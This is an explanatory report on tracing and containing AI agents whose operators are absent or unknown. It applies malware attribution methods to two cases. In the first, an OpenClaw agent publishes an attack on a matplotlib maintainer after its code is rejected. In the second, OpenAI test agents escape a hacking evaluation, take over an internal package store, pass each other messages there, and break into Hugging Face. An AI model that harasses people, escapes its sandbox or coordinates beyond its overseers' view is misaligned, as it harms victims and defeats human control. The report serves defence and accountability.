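# Tracing, Containing and Answering for AI Agents Under Loose Control

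## Agents under loose control, and how malware is traced and stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. It can read a web page, run a command or send an email, and then choose its next step based on the result. Companies and individuals use agents to write code, answer customers and test networks for weaknesses. An agent may work for hours without anyone watching.

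When an agent does harm and the people affected cannot tell whose it is, they have two jobs, attribution and containment. Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, which software, account and person are behind an observed action. Containment means ending the agent's ability to act or spread, which doesn't require finding the owner. Security specialists have done both for decades with malware, software written to steal or do damage on other people's computers. They have developed methods for both jobs and learned from some embarrassing cases how those methods fail.

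### What an agent consists of, and who holds the parts

The model takes in text and returns text. It usually runs on the servers of a vendor, the company that hosts the model and logs each call to it against an account. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a request to use one of them, for instance to run a certain command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. This loop continues until a reply contains no further request or someone ends it. A session is one continuous series of such calls, which the vendor records under one account.

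| Part | What it does | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the text it receives into a reply, which may include a request to use a tool | The vendor |
| Harness | Runs the loop and carries out the requests | The operator, often on a machine rented from a hosting company |
| Tools | Give access to a browser, a command line, an email account and so on | The operator at one end, other companies' services at the other |
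| Credentials | Passwords and keys that open those services | The operator keeps copies; the company that issued them can cancel them |
| Memory | Notes, standing instructions and past exchanges, which the harness feeds back to the model | The operator, on the harness's disk |

The operator here is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the accounts it uses. A hosting company may own the machine that runs the harness without knowing what is running on it. Some developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. If the operator runs one of these open-weight models on its own hardware, no vendor is involved in running it and no outside company logs the calls.

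The party affected by the agent's actions has none of these parts. It has its own logs and any artifacts, which are recoverable files or records that the agent left behind.

### Forms of loose control

An agent is under loose control when its operator is unknown, absent, barely supervising it or unable to direct it.

- The operator barely supervises it. The agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, was working largely on its own.
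- Outsiders steer it. An agent that sorts its operator's email opens a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions, and follows them.
- The operator has abandoned it. Someone loses interest in an agent that posts on social media but never shuts down the rented server, and a forgotten credit card goes on paying for the model.
- It has escaped from a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 came out of a security evaluation.
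- Its operator is in hiding. In 2025 the vendor Anthropic reported that a group with likely links to China had used its Claude Code agents to spy on roughly 30 organisations, a case that the security company Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* takes as its starting point.

An agent with a hidden operator may in fact be tightly controlled, but for outsiders who do not know whom to contact, the practical situation is much the same as if it were loosely controlled. An agent can also be under loose control in more than one way. For example, an abandoned agent with an open inbox will still take instructions from strangers.

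### What "who did it?" asks

In a hypothetical case, a small online shop discovers that something logged in overnight with an employee's password, copied the customer list and posted it on a public site. The owner asks who did it, a question that combines several others.

She may want to know whether the act came from a harness with a certain set of tools, an ordinary script or a person typing. If it was an agent, she can also ask which model it ran on, though the answer narrows the search very little when the model has a great many customers. Identifying the account is more useful, since a vendor can suspend it and a court can demand its records. But people steal accounts, share them and open them under false names, so linking an account to a person takes separate evidence. Even if investigators find the person, the account records may not show whether he asked for the act. He may have told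 the agent to steal the list, or he may have told it to research the competition and left it unattended. A stranger may also have planted the instruction in a web page that the agent read.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides malware investigators' work into three levels: tactical (how the intruder got in), operational (what sort of operation and attacker were involved) and strategic (who is responsible, and why). Their conclusions become less certain at each successive level. Investigators can establish from log files how someone entered a network, but they can rarely infer a motive from the attacker's code, so the strategic answer always involves some judgement.

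Linking an online identity to a person requires its own techniques. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, started from the handle "cpyy", which kept turning up in a set of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a real name. The man had posted photographs online, including a folder labelled "office" that showed military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai. Hartley matched the building to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the chain of evidence convincing, though they report that other leading firms, including FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of this kind of research into personas.

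At the top of the ladder, *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) separates the "adversary operator", who carries out the intrusion, from the "adversary customer", who stands to benefit and may be someone else. ("Operator" here means the hacker at the keyboard, a narrower sense than the one above.) The model's first axiom is that behind every intrusion there is an adversary taking a step towards an intended goal. The shop owner's last question, whether anyone actually wanted this, therefore hardly arises in the model, although it had already come up in 1988, when the Morris worm got away from its author.

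### Why the evidence is split

The shop's logs contain the login, its time, the network address it came from and the files it touched. The vendor's logs contain an account, the text that went into the model and the requests that came out. The vendor can find the command that the model requested and usually the output that the harness sent back, but it has no record of what the harness did in between or of anything the operator did by hand. The shop has a record of the command's effects but not of the instructions that led to it. Only the harness's disk is likely to hold both the instructions and the effects, and it belongs to the operator, whom investigators are still trying to find. Without that disk, someone has to match times and contents across the logs of organisations that have no obligation to help each other and may be in different countries.

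Conscia divides the evidence in the same way. A victim can reconstruct what happened inside its own network, while an AI provider may be able to tell which tools an account invoked and whether activities that look separate belong together. Conscia concludes that naming the person or country behind an attack may increasingly require data that only a few organisations have. The claim of a trend has little support, since it comes from a company blog post about one reported campaign. The division of evidence doesn't depend on that trend, because it follows from where the parts of an agent are located.

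Investigators of computer intrusions have long complained of partial evidence. Rid and Buchanan borrow the intelligence services' word "aperture" for the range of sources available to an investigator. In the Moonlight Maze intrusions, which came to light in 1998, spies took documents from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators began with forensic data from the breached machines, then used intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead imagery of suspect buildings, to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. This outside material let them attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan infer that states with capable intelligence agencies will be better at attribution than even very good private companies.

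### How analysts trace malware

An investigation usually starts with an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that marks a known intrusion. It may be an address, a scrap of text or a hash, a short value computed from a file's entire content. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a defender can scan thousands of machines for known malware by comparing hashes. Rid and Buchanan add behavioural indicators, which are combinations of actions that an analyst has seen before, such as repeated emails in a certain style to junior staff, followed by unauthorised remote logins that deliver a certain program.

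*The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders take them away. David Bianco wrote it after the security company Mandiant published its report on APT1, a Chinese hacking group, in February 2013. Defenders had seized on the report's long list of domain names, but he thought almost none of them were using the material well. File hashes are at the bottom of the pyramid, because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash. Network addresses are nearly as easy to replace. A new domain name has to be registered, which means waiting perhaps a day or two. The middle of the pyramid holds small peculiarities that a tool leaves on a network or a disk, such as a misplaced space in the text it uses to identify itself to web servers. An attacker who loses one of these has to work out what gave him away and fix it. Losing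 a whole tool causes him more trouble, since he must find or write another and learn to use it.

Bianco puts tactics, techniques and procedures, the habitual ways an attacker works, at the top. His example is "pass the hash", in which an intruder logs in with the stolen scrambled form of a password without learning the password itself. A defender who can detect that trick in the login records doesn't need to know which program performed it, and the attacker has to learn new habits or give up. Bianco argues from experience and offers no measurements, but the ranking is still used. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on it in a method for writing detections that attackers find hard to evade.

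The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble losing them causes the attacker, not by how well they identify him. Bianco's *On the Misuse of Indicators* (2013), written a few months later, separates indicators that detect an intrusion from those that attribute one. The Chinese domain service 3322.org was excellent for detection, since most traffic to it on the networks he had watched was suspicious or worse. It was close to useless for attribution, because probably hundreds of different attackers used it at once. Other indicators are useful for attribution but not detection. If a group often hijacks one particular grammar website, a reference to that site in a confirmed intrusion is a small piece of evidence against the group, but an alarm on all traffic to the site would mostly flag innocent visitors, such as technical writers.

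Analysts work outwards from the first indicator. In the Diamond Model, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements form the corners of a diamond, and an analyst who knows one can use it to look for its neighbours, which Caltagirone and colleagues call pivoting. In their worked example, a company finds malware on its network. Its analysts take the program apart and find the domain name from which it receives commands. They look up the domain's network address, search the firewall's logs for it, and discover other infected machines in the building. Finally, they check who registered the address, which with luck gives them a lead on a person.

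That last step depends partly on luck, because attackers register infrastructure under false names and prefer to work through other people's machines. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that the adversary owns or controls from infrastructure that belongs to an intermediary, often an unwitting one. The victim usually sees only the intermediary, perhaps a hijacked home computer, and mistakes it for the attacker. But infrastructure takes money and effort to set up, so attackers reuse it, which helps investigators link one operation to another. When a team at Command Five investigated an intrusion called SKHack, it looked up who had registered the domains that the malware contacted and found many more under the same registrant, including some that had played no part in the attack. Even a false name helps investigators if the attacker keeps using it. Rid and Buchanan point out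 that rented servers are also useful to investigators because the rental company has registration records and logs.

Code works in a similar way, because programmers reuse what they have written and analysts can compare samples for shared passages. The spying program Duqu appeared after Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and contained some of the same key modules. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both, because hardly anyone else could have had the code. That inference fails when the shared code is widely available. FireEye has also described "digital quartermasters", suppliers who equip a range of affiliated groups with the same software. A match in such a case may identify the supplier but not which customer broke in.

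Analysts also study habits that have little to do with the attack. The American indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 noted that activity on their infrastructure dropped overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime, Shanghai time. Kaspersky's researchers suspected that Spanish speakers were behind the spying program Careto, partly because its developers had put a Spanish curse in the name of an encryption key. Rid and Buchanan include both kinds of clue but warn that either is easy to fake. Plain mistakes are better evidence. The operator of the Silk Road drug market advertised it under a username he had also used in a post asking for technical help, which gave an email address containing his real name.

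What comes out of all this is an estimate, and analysts disagree about how to write it down. Caltagirone and colleagues record an event as a list of pairs, each of which joins a feature to a confidence value of its own:

E = ⟨⟨Adversary, Confidence⟩, ⟨Capability, Confidence⟩, ⟨Infrastructure, Confidence⟩, ⟨Victim, Confidence⟩, …⟩

The pairs that follow cover the time, the phase of the attack, its result and so on. The notation lets an analyst record near certainty about the server and none about the person. Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave the confidence value undefined so that each organisation can use its own scale, so one team's 0.8 need not equal another's. Rid and Buchanan suspect that the formal notation implies more precision than anyone has. They want analysts to use words of estimative probability instead, such as the "likely" and "almost certainly" found in intelligence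 reports, and to state openly what they do not know.

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution works, and has long worked, for those who put in enough time, skill and money. This is somewhat too optimistic, because they took almost all their examples from reports that security companies chose to publish, and they concede that the most convincing evidence in those reports came from attackers' mistakes. The examples presumably under-represent careful attackers. They presumably also under-represent small victims, because the effort spent on an investigation depends largely on the damage, and a breach without obvious damage may never be investigated.

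### The forged fingerprint of Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a computer worm struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It temporarily paralysed IT systems just before the opening ceremony, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Analysts soon suspected different attackers. Intezer, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, found links to China, as SecurityWeek reported. Others linked the worm to Lazarus, a group with ties to North Korea.

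The evidence linking the worm to Lazarus looked strong. Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, reports that the worm's wiper, the component that destroys files, overwrote them with zeroes in 4,096-byte blocks, much as an earlier Lazarus wiper had. Kaspersky's analysts considered this weak evidence of a connection. They then examined the file's Rich header, an undocumented block that Microsoft's build software writes into Windows programs, listing which tools produced the program's components and how many each produced. The wiper's header was identical to that of a known Lazarus sample. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying that the fingerprint was a "100% match" with Lazarus components and overlapped with no other file, clean or malicious, known to the company.

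The analysts then found that the header did not match the program around it. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. Yet the program referred to a Windows library that did not exist when that version came out, and its opening instructions had a form that only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts rebuilt equivalent code with the 2010 version, they got an entirely different header. Someone had copied the program's original header from a Lazarus file.

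Another copy of the wiper strengthened the case that the first file's Rich header was forged. Someone in France uploaded this copy to a malware-scanning service on 9 February. Its timestamp gave a creation time of 10:42, after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang at around 9:00 GMT. It lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a machine down, and its Rich header looked genuine. Securelist infers that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Timestamps are also easy to alter, and Securelist hedges on that point, but the mismatch inside the first file doesn't depend on the second file's timestamp.

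Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the culprit. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* found many leads in the code similarities but nothing conclusive. In March 2018, Kaspersky called attribution an open question, but noted that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting provider previously used by the Russian-speaking group Sofacy. On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six Russian hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) identifies them as Russian military intelligence officers and includes Olympic Destroyer in its list of malware. The charges have not been tested at trial. If they are correct, Kaspersky's clue pointed to the right country but the wrong group, because analysts track the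 officers' unit as Sandworm, which is separate from Sofacy.

The forgers chose a good indicator to fake. Analysts find an indicator convincing when it matches only one group, which makes it worth the effort of forging.

### How defenders stop malware

Defenders can stop malware without knowing who wrote it. The simplest measure is to cut the infected machine off from the network, either by unplugging its network cable or by using security software that blocks all traffic except the investigators' own. Where possible, administrators leave the machine switched on, because turning it off erases its working memory, and investigators can sometimes use that memory to reconstruct the commands an attacker issued. Isolating one machine does not stop copies of the malware on other machines.

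An intruder who has collected passwords may no longer need the malware, so defenders also change passwords, cancel keys and end open logins. Open logins are easy to miss. Many services issue a token at login that stays valid for hours or weeks, and changing the password does not always cancel it. An intruder who still has access to a machine can also steal new passwords entered there, so defenders need to remove the intruder first.

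Both measures apply to computers that the defender controls. To reach other infected computers, defenders target the channel through which the malware receives its commands. In sinkholing, as Caltagirone and colleagues define it, defenders take over part of the adversary's infrastructure, so that the adversary can no longer use it and infected machines connect to the defenders instead. These connections show the defenders where the machines are. Kaspersky used sinkholes to find victims of the Red October spying campaign around the world.

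Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, made the technique harder to use. Each infected machine calculated 250 domain names from the day's date and tried to contact them for orders, so the worm's creators needed to register only one. Researchers worked out the calculation and could predict the names, and a coalition of Microsoft, security companies and domain registries began to register or block them first. In March 2009 the creators released a version that generated 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, the endings such as .com or .de, so the coalition needed the cooperation of registries around the world. That version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another without using a domain. The sinkholes largely cut the creators off from the worm and allowed researchers to count infections, which numbered in the millions.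 But they didn't remove the worm from infected machines, and large numbers still carried it years later.

A kill switch is a condition in malware's code that makes it quit. WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days of its appearance on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, found a long nonsensical domain name in the code, saw that nobody owned it and registered it, meaning to set up a sinkhole. Every copy of WannaCry tried to contact that domain before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins guessed that the check was a clumsy defence against analysts, whose test systems often answer every request. The registration cost him about ten dollars and stopped most of the outbreak the same day. It did not restore files that were already encrypted or protect computers that could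 not reach the domain. The American government publicly blamed North Korea for the attack that December.

Takedowns need the police because they involve seizing other people's servers. Emotet had grown from a banking trojan into a delivery service through which other criminals bought access to infected machines. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred of its servers at once and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. They then used Emotet's update channel to distribute a file that removed the malware on 25 April. By November Emotet's operators had rebuilt it with the help of Trickbot, another criminal network, whose infected machines the January operation had not affected.

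Public exposure alone is sometimes enough to stop attackers. Rid and Buchanan collected cases in which attackers shut down their operations after a security company published a report, even when the report named no suspect. Careto's operators dismantled their servers within an hour of publication. APT1 was inactive for 41 days after Mandiant's report and remained less active than usual for nearly 160 days after it. NetTraveler's operators, however, moved their servers to Hong Kong and continued.

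## Finding the owner of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. For most of a week nobody claimed the agent. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts he wrote as events unfolded.

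### The rejected code

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that works in the background on its user's machine and had appeared only weeks earlier. It had an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep and discuss their code. According to Willison (2026), the account proposed a change in response to a task for a minor speed improvement, labelled "Good first issue". Willison thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated, and the crustacean emoji on the account's profile suggested that it ran on OpenClaw.

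Shambaugh closed the proposal. In the first of his posts, which jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he explains that coding agents had flooded the project with poor contributions, so it now required a human who could show they understood any new code. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and it took him longer to describe the problem and measure the gain than it would have taken to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-specific to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the proposal from anyone.

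The agent replied on GitHub with a link to its blog, where it had posted 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Another post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), said he was protecting his ego and listed next steps, including to "monitor if Scott responds or doubles down". Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

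### What the public traces showed

Shambaugh had more evidence than the shop owner in the earlier example because the agent acted in public. GitHub displayed the agent's comments and code submissions with timestamps.

The account's history was the easiest evidence to read. The agent had a blog, posts and code submissions from before the dispute, so nobody had invented the persona for this quarrel. But the history led only to the agent's own accounts.

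In a comment in the public repository that held the blog's source files, the agent wrote that its operator had told it after the attack to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. In the same comment, it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh advised against relying much on the comment, which seems right, because a model can produce a fluent account of its own history whether or not it has any record of that history.

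Shambaugh asked his readers for help extracting the agent's activity times, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how. Shambaugh then built a fuller dataset and found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. He also plotted the activity by time of day, the kind of evidence that had supported the indictment of the five Chinese officers. This did not help identify the owner. Much of the agent's activity consisted of replies to other people, so Shambaugh thought the plot mostly reflected when American users were active.

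The writing had familiar signs of model prose, such as em dashes, bold type and an unvarying tone. The agent had also produced long, researched posts back to back, with factual errors, faster than a person could have written them by hand. This was good evidence that a model wrote the text, but it had no bearing on who, if anyone, had asked for it.

None of this identified the owner. Shambaugh ended his third post by asking the owner to come forward, anonymously if they wished. He proposed that anyone claiming to be the owner send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove they controlled the account without revealing who they were.

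### The operator comes forward

The operator came forward six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's blog. No one had traced them, and no one has publicly named them since. Shambaugh says he found a few hints about their location and demographic but won't share the clues, because he doesn't want a witch hunt.

Access to the blog is some evidence that the author controlled the agent's accounts, but it isn't conclusive, since the agent could post there too. Shambaugh also compared the writing and found that the new post had spelling mistakes and wandered more than the agent's writing. Its apostrophes were curly where the agent's were straight, which suggested that someone had written it in a word processor and pasted it in.

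This account of the agent's instructions and supervision comes from its operator, who described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several vendors so that no single company had the full picture. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work, and to set up its own scheduled reminders for nearly all of this. The operator's messages were five to ten words long, and the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on its code.

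The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh's copy of the statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, given the denials on either side. The operator says that after the agent passed on the angry reactions, they replied only that it "should act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for another six days. Shambaugh guesses they were too curious about how the experiment would turn out. He asked them to shut the agent down, and it then went quiet on GitHub. GitHub could have suspended the account itself, and Shambaugh asked it not to delete the record.

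The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, one of several text files that OpenClaw keeps on disk and feeds to the model. It begins by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It also includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

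An agent can edit this file, and OpenClaw's default version invites it to. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator says they can't tell when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared, and assumes the agent picked them up on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A later post by the agent contains a matching copy of the file, minus the last several lines. The match is weak corroboration because the operator controlled both sources.

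### Whether anyone ordered the attack

Press reports such as The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* relied on Shambaugh's account in describing the agent as fully autonomous. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) files the case under a title that includes the word "allegedly". Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) repeated Shambaugh's summary, and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) thought it much more likely that a person had been involved at every step.

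Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. The 59-hour stretch of activity is strong evidence against the last possibility and makes constant human involvement unlikely, since people sleep. But it barely helps distinguish between the first two. An agent would work through the night whether it was left alone or its operator sent it one vindictive message in the eighth hour. If the activity pattern is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't change their relative odds. Shambaugh called the pattern good evidence of autonomy. It is if autonomy means running unattended, but it doesn't establish who had the idea for the attack.

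Other facts suggest that the agent was not a troll's tool. It later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, and the attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the blog. But the operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have invented the file. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story going viral, so the attention could be profitable, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent.

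His 75% is a reasonable guess, but it relies on the testimony of the person with the most to gain from that answer. Feenberg is right that the prompts would be better evidence. The operator published the personality file but not the message history, which could also be edited, so someone would need to check it against the vendors' logs. Because the operator rotated between vendors, that check would require records from several companies.

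Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. That may be true for the next target, but the answer matters much more for deciding how much blame the operator bears, which is partly a legal question.

### Timing as evidence of autonomy

Timing analysis starts from the expectation that software on a schedule acts at even intervals while a person acts when it suits them. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean. Perfectly even intervals give zero. Three invented accounts, each with six posts, show how it behaves:

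| Account | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wakes every four hours or so and always posts | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| B: posts when its owner prompts it | 0.2, 0.5, 9, 0.3, 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| C: posts every four hours, with one long silence | 4, 4, 4, 4, 44 | 12 | 16 | 1.33 |

The measure separates A from B easily. But C scores as more irregular than B even though nobody is steering it, perhaps because it found nothing worth posting for a while or the website was down.

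Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, applied this measure to Moltbook. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to run through a list of tasks, and Li reasoned that agents left to it would post at even intervals. Li observed 55,932 accounts over fourteen days, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, Li classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest unclassified. This is probably the study that Shambaugh cites for the claim that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but Li's figure is a share of accounts, not of activity. It also excludes the 82% of accounts that posted too seldom, and Li inferred human influence from irregular timing.

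Li could not test the labels against accounts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, because none were available. The timing categories were not significantly associated with the content of the posts or the features of the owners' Twitter accounts. The main evidence for the labels comes from a security shutdown that, according to Li, took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first.

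That support is weaker than it looks. Li describes dropping intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention adjusting for the shutdown. Over the fourteen days, an agent that posted exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap would have 73 four-hour intervals and one of 44 hours. Its coefficient would be about 1.02, just inside the human-influenced range. Accounts active both before the shutdown and straight after it would all have such a gap, so some of their irregularity may come from the outage. Li's start and end times for the shutdown are nearly 68 hours apart, which would make the effect larger. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the opposite about the restart, that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before the human operators did. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

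A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), instead attributes irregular timing to scripts that work in bursts and then go idle. It examined the 100 busiest Moltbook agents that were still active near the end of a 40-day period, counting comments as well as posts and setting the threshold for "irregular" at 0.7. By that standard 99 of the 100 were irregular, yet their median intervals were under four minutes. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type.

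They also give the default heartbeat as 30 minutes, whereas Li gives four hours or more for Moltbook. The platform changed its instruction files several times, which may explain the difference, but the difference matters for the method. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts at random on a fraction p of those occasions, its coefficient of variation tends towards √(1 − p). An agent that posts on a tenth of its wakings would therefore score about 0.95 with no human involved. Regular timing is ambiguous too. MJ Rathbun's operator says they told the agent to schedule its own work, so its regular activity doesn't show whether they also told it to go after Shambaugh.

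Timing is more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four Moltbook accounts that had produced 32% of the comments in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests a shared script. Their texts varied more than one would expect from a single operator, so it is unclear how many people were behind them. Timing can also help identify software. In tests of web-browsing agents, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Claude sent requests quickly and consistently across repeated trials, while Gemini was slow but evenly paced. Such a match would narrow down the product, but that product may have millions of users.

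### How far one case goes

The matplotlib case cannot show how often agents do this or how often their owners come forward. Shambaugh was also an unusual target, because he recognised that he was dealing with an agent, had experimented with similar tools and had readers who sent him forensic help. The owner came forward only after the story had spread widely, and most victims could not count on that kind of pressure. Even so, the case shows that an agent can work in full public view without leading investigators to its owner. There were plenty of traces and many people were looking, but the owner still chose when to come forward and how much to reveal.

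## Finding who ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face

MJ Rathbun's owner knew whose agent it was and kept quiet, but when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even their operator didn't know at first that they were its own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been testing how well its agents could hack when some of them left their test environment. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but nobody at either company realised whose agents they were until 20 July, when it came up in a conversation about cancelling passwords.

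### The two companies' timelines

The test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the exercises without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and discovered they could leave notes for one another there.

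| Date (UTC) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags network scanning. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. | |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashes, staff find that someone has taken it over. They take it offline. | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | |
| 11–13 July | Agents in the tests attack Hugging Face. | Staff lock the agents out on 13 July. |
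| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion and says it does not know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data. | |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and ask for their cancellation. | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them. |
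| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible. | |
| 27 July | | The company publishes a detailed reconstruction. |

Some of the dates are uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than the report does.

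### Why the early alerts did not end it

The people who handled the 27 June alert linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't say why, but the staff may have dismissed the alert because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker.

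The second alert was harder to dismiss. The agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and the responders who came to repair it found an unauthorized administrator account. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had a rebuilt copy running with the known security flaws fixed, and had reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

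These are sensible and mostly standard measures against malware, but they are meant for an intruder from outside. Here the operator repaired the damage and then launched tens of thousands more agents on the same exercises. Some of the exercises were probably impossible, which gave agents a reason to look for a way around them. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

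OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Yet its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using one in late May. So the company had the relevant facts weeks before the intrusion, but they had not reached the people who could have connected them.

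### What Hugging Face could tell from its side

Hugging Face had none of this background. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected several signals. 11 and 12 July were a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that this one did not reach anyone until Monday.

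Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who the attacker was. This locked the agents out, but most of the attack had already stopped for another reason. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven they identified as main coordinators. They don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed the agents. The remaining agents were still dangerous, and copied source code from Hugging Face early on 13 July. When an attack fades after a victim takes countermeasures, the victim can't tell from its own logs how much those measures contributed.

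Hugging Face had better evidence than victims usually do. The agents launched the attack from a machine that belonged to neither company, a sandbox for running code that somebody had rented from the cloud provider Modal. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that machine. The shop owner in the earlier example would have had only the shop's own logs. Hugging Face's full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company matched against its own platform's logs. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the summary.

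Using these, Hugging Face had established by 16 July that an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion. It also thought, correctly, that the harness was built for security research. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later told the Slush conference in Helsinki that the security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon concluded that this was not an ordinary human attack. One person working by hand is unlikely to make hundreds of attempts in parallel.

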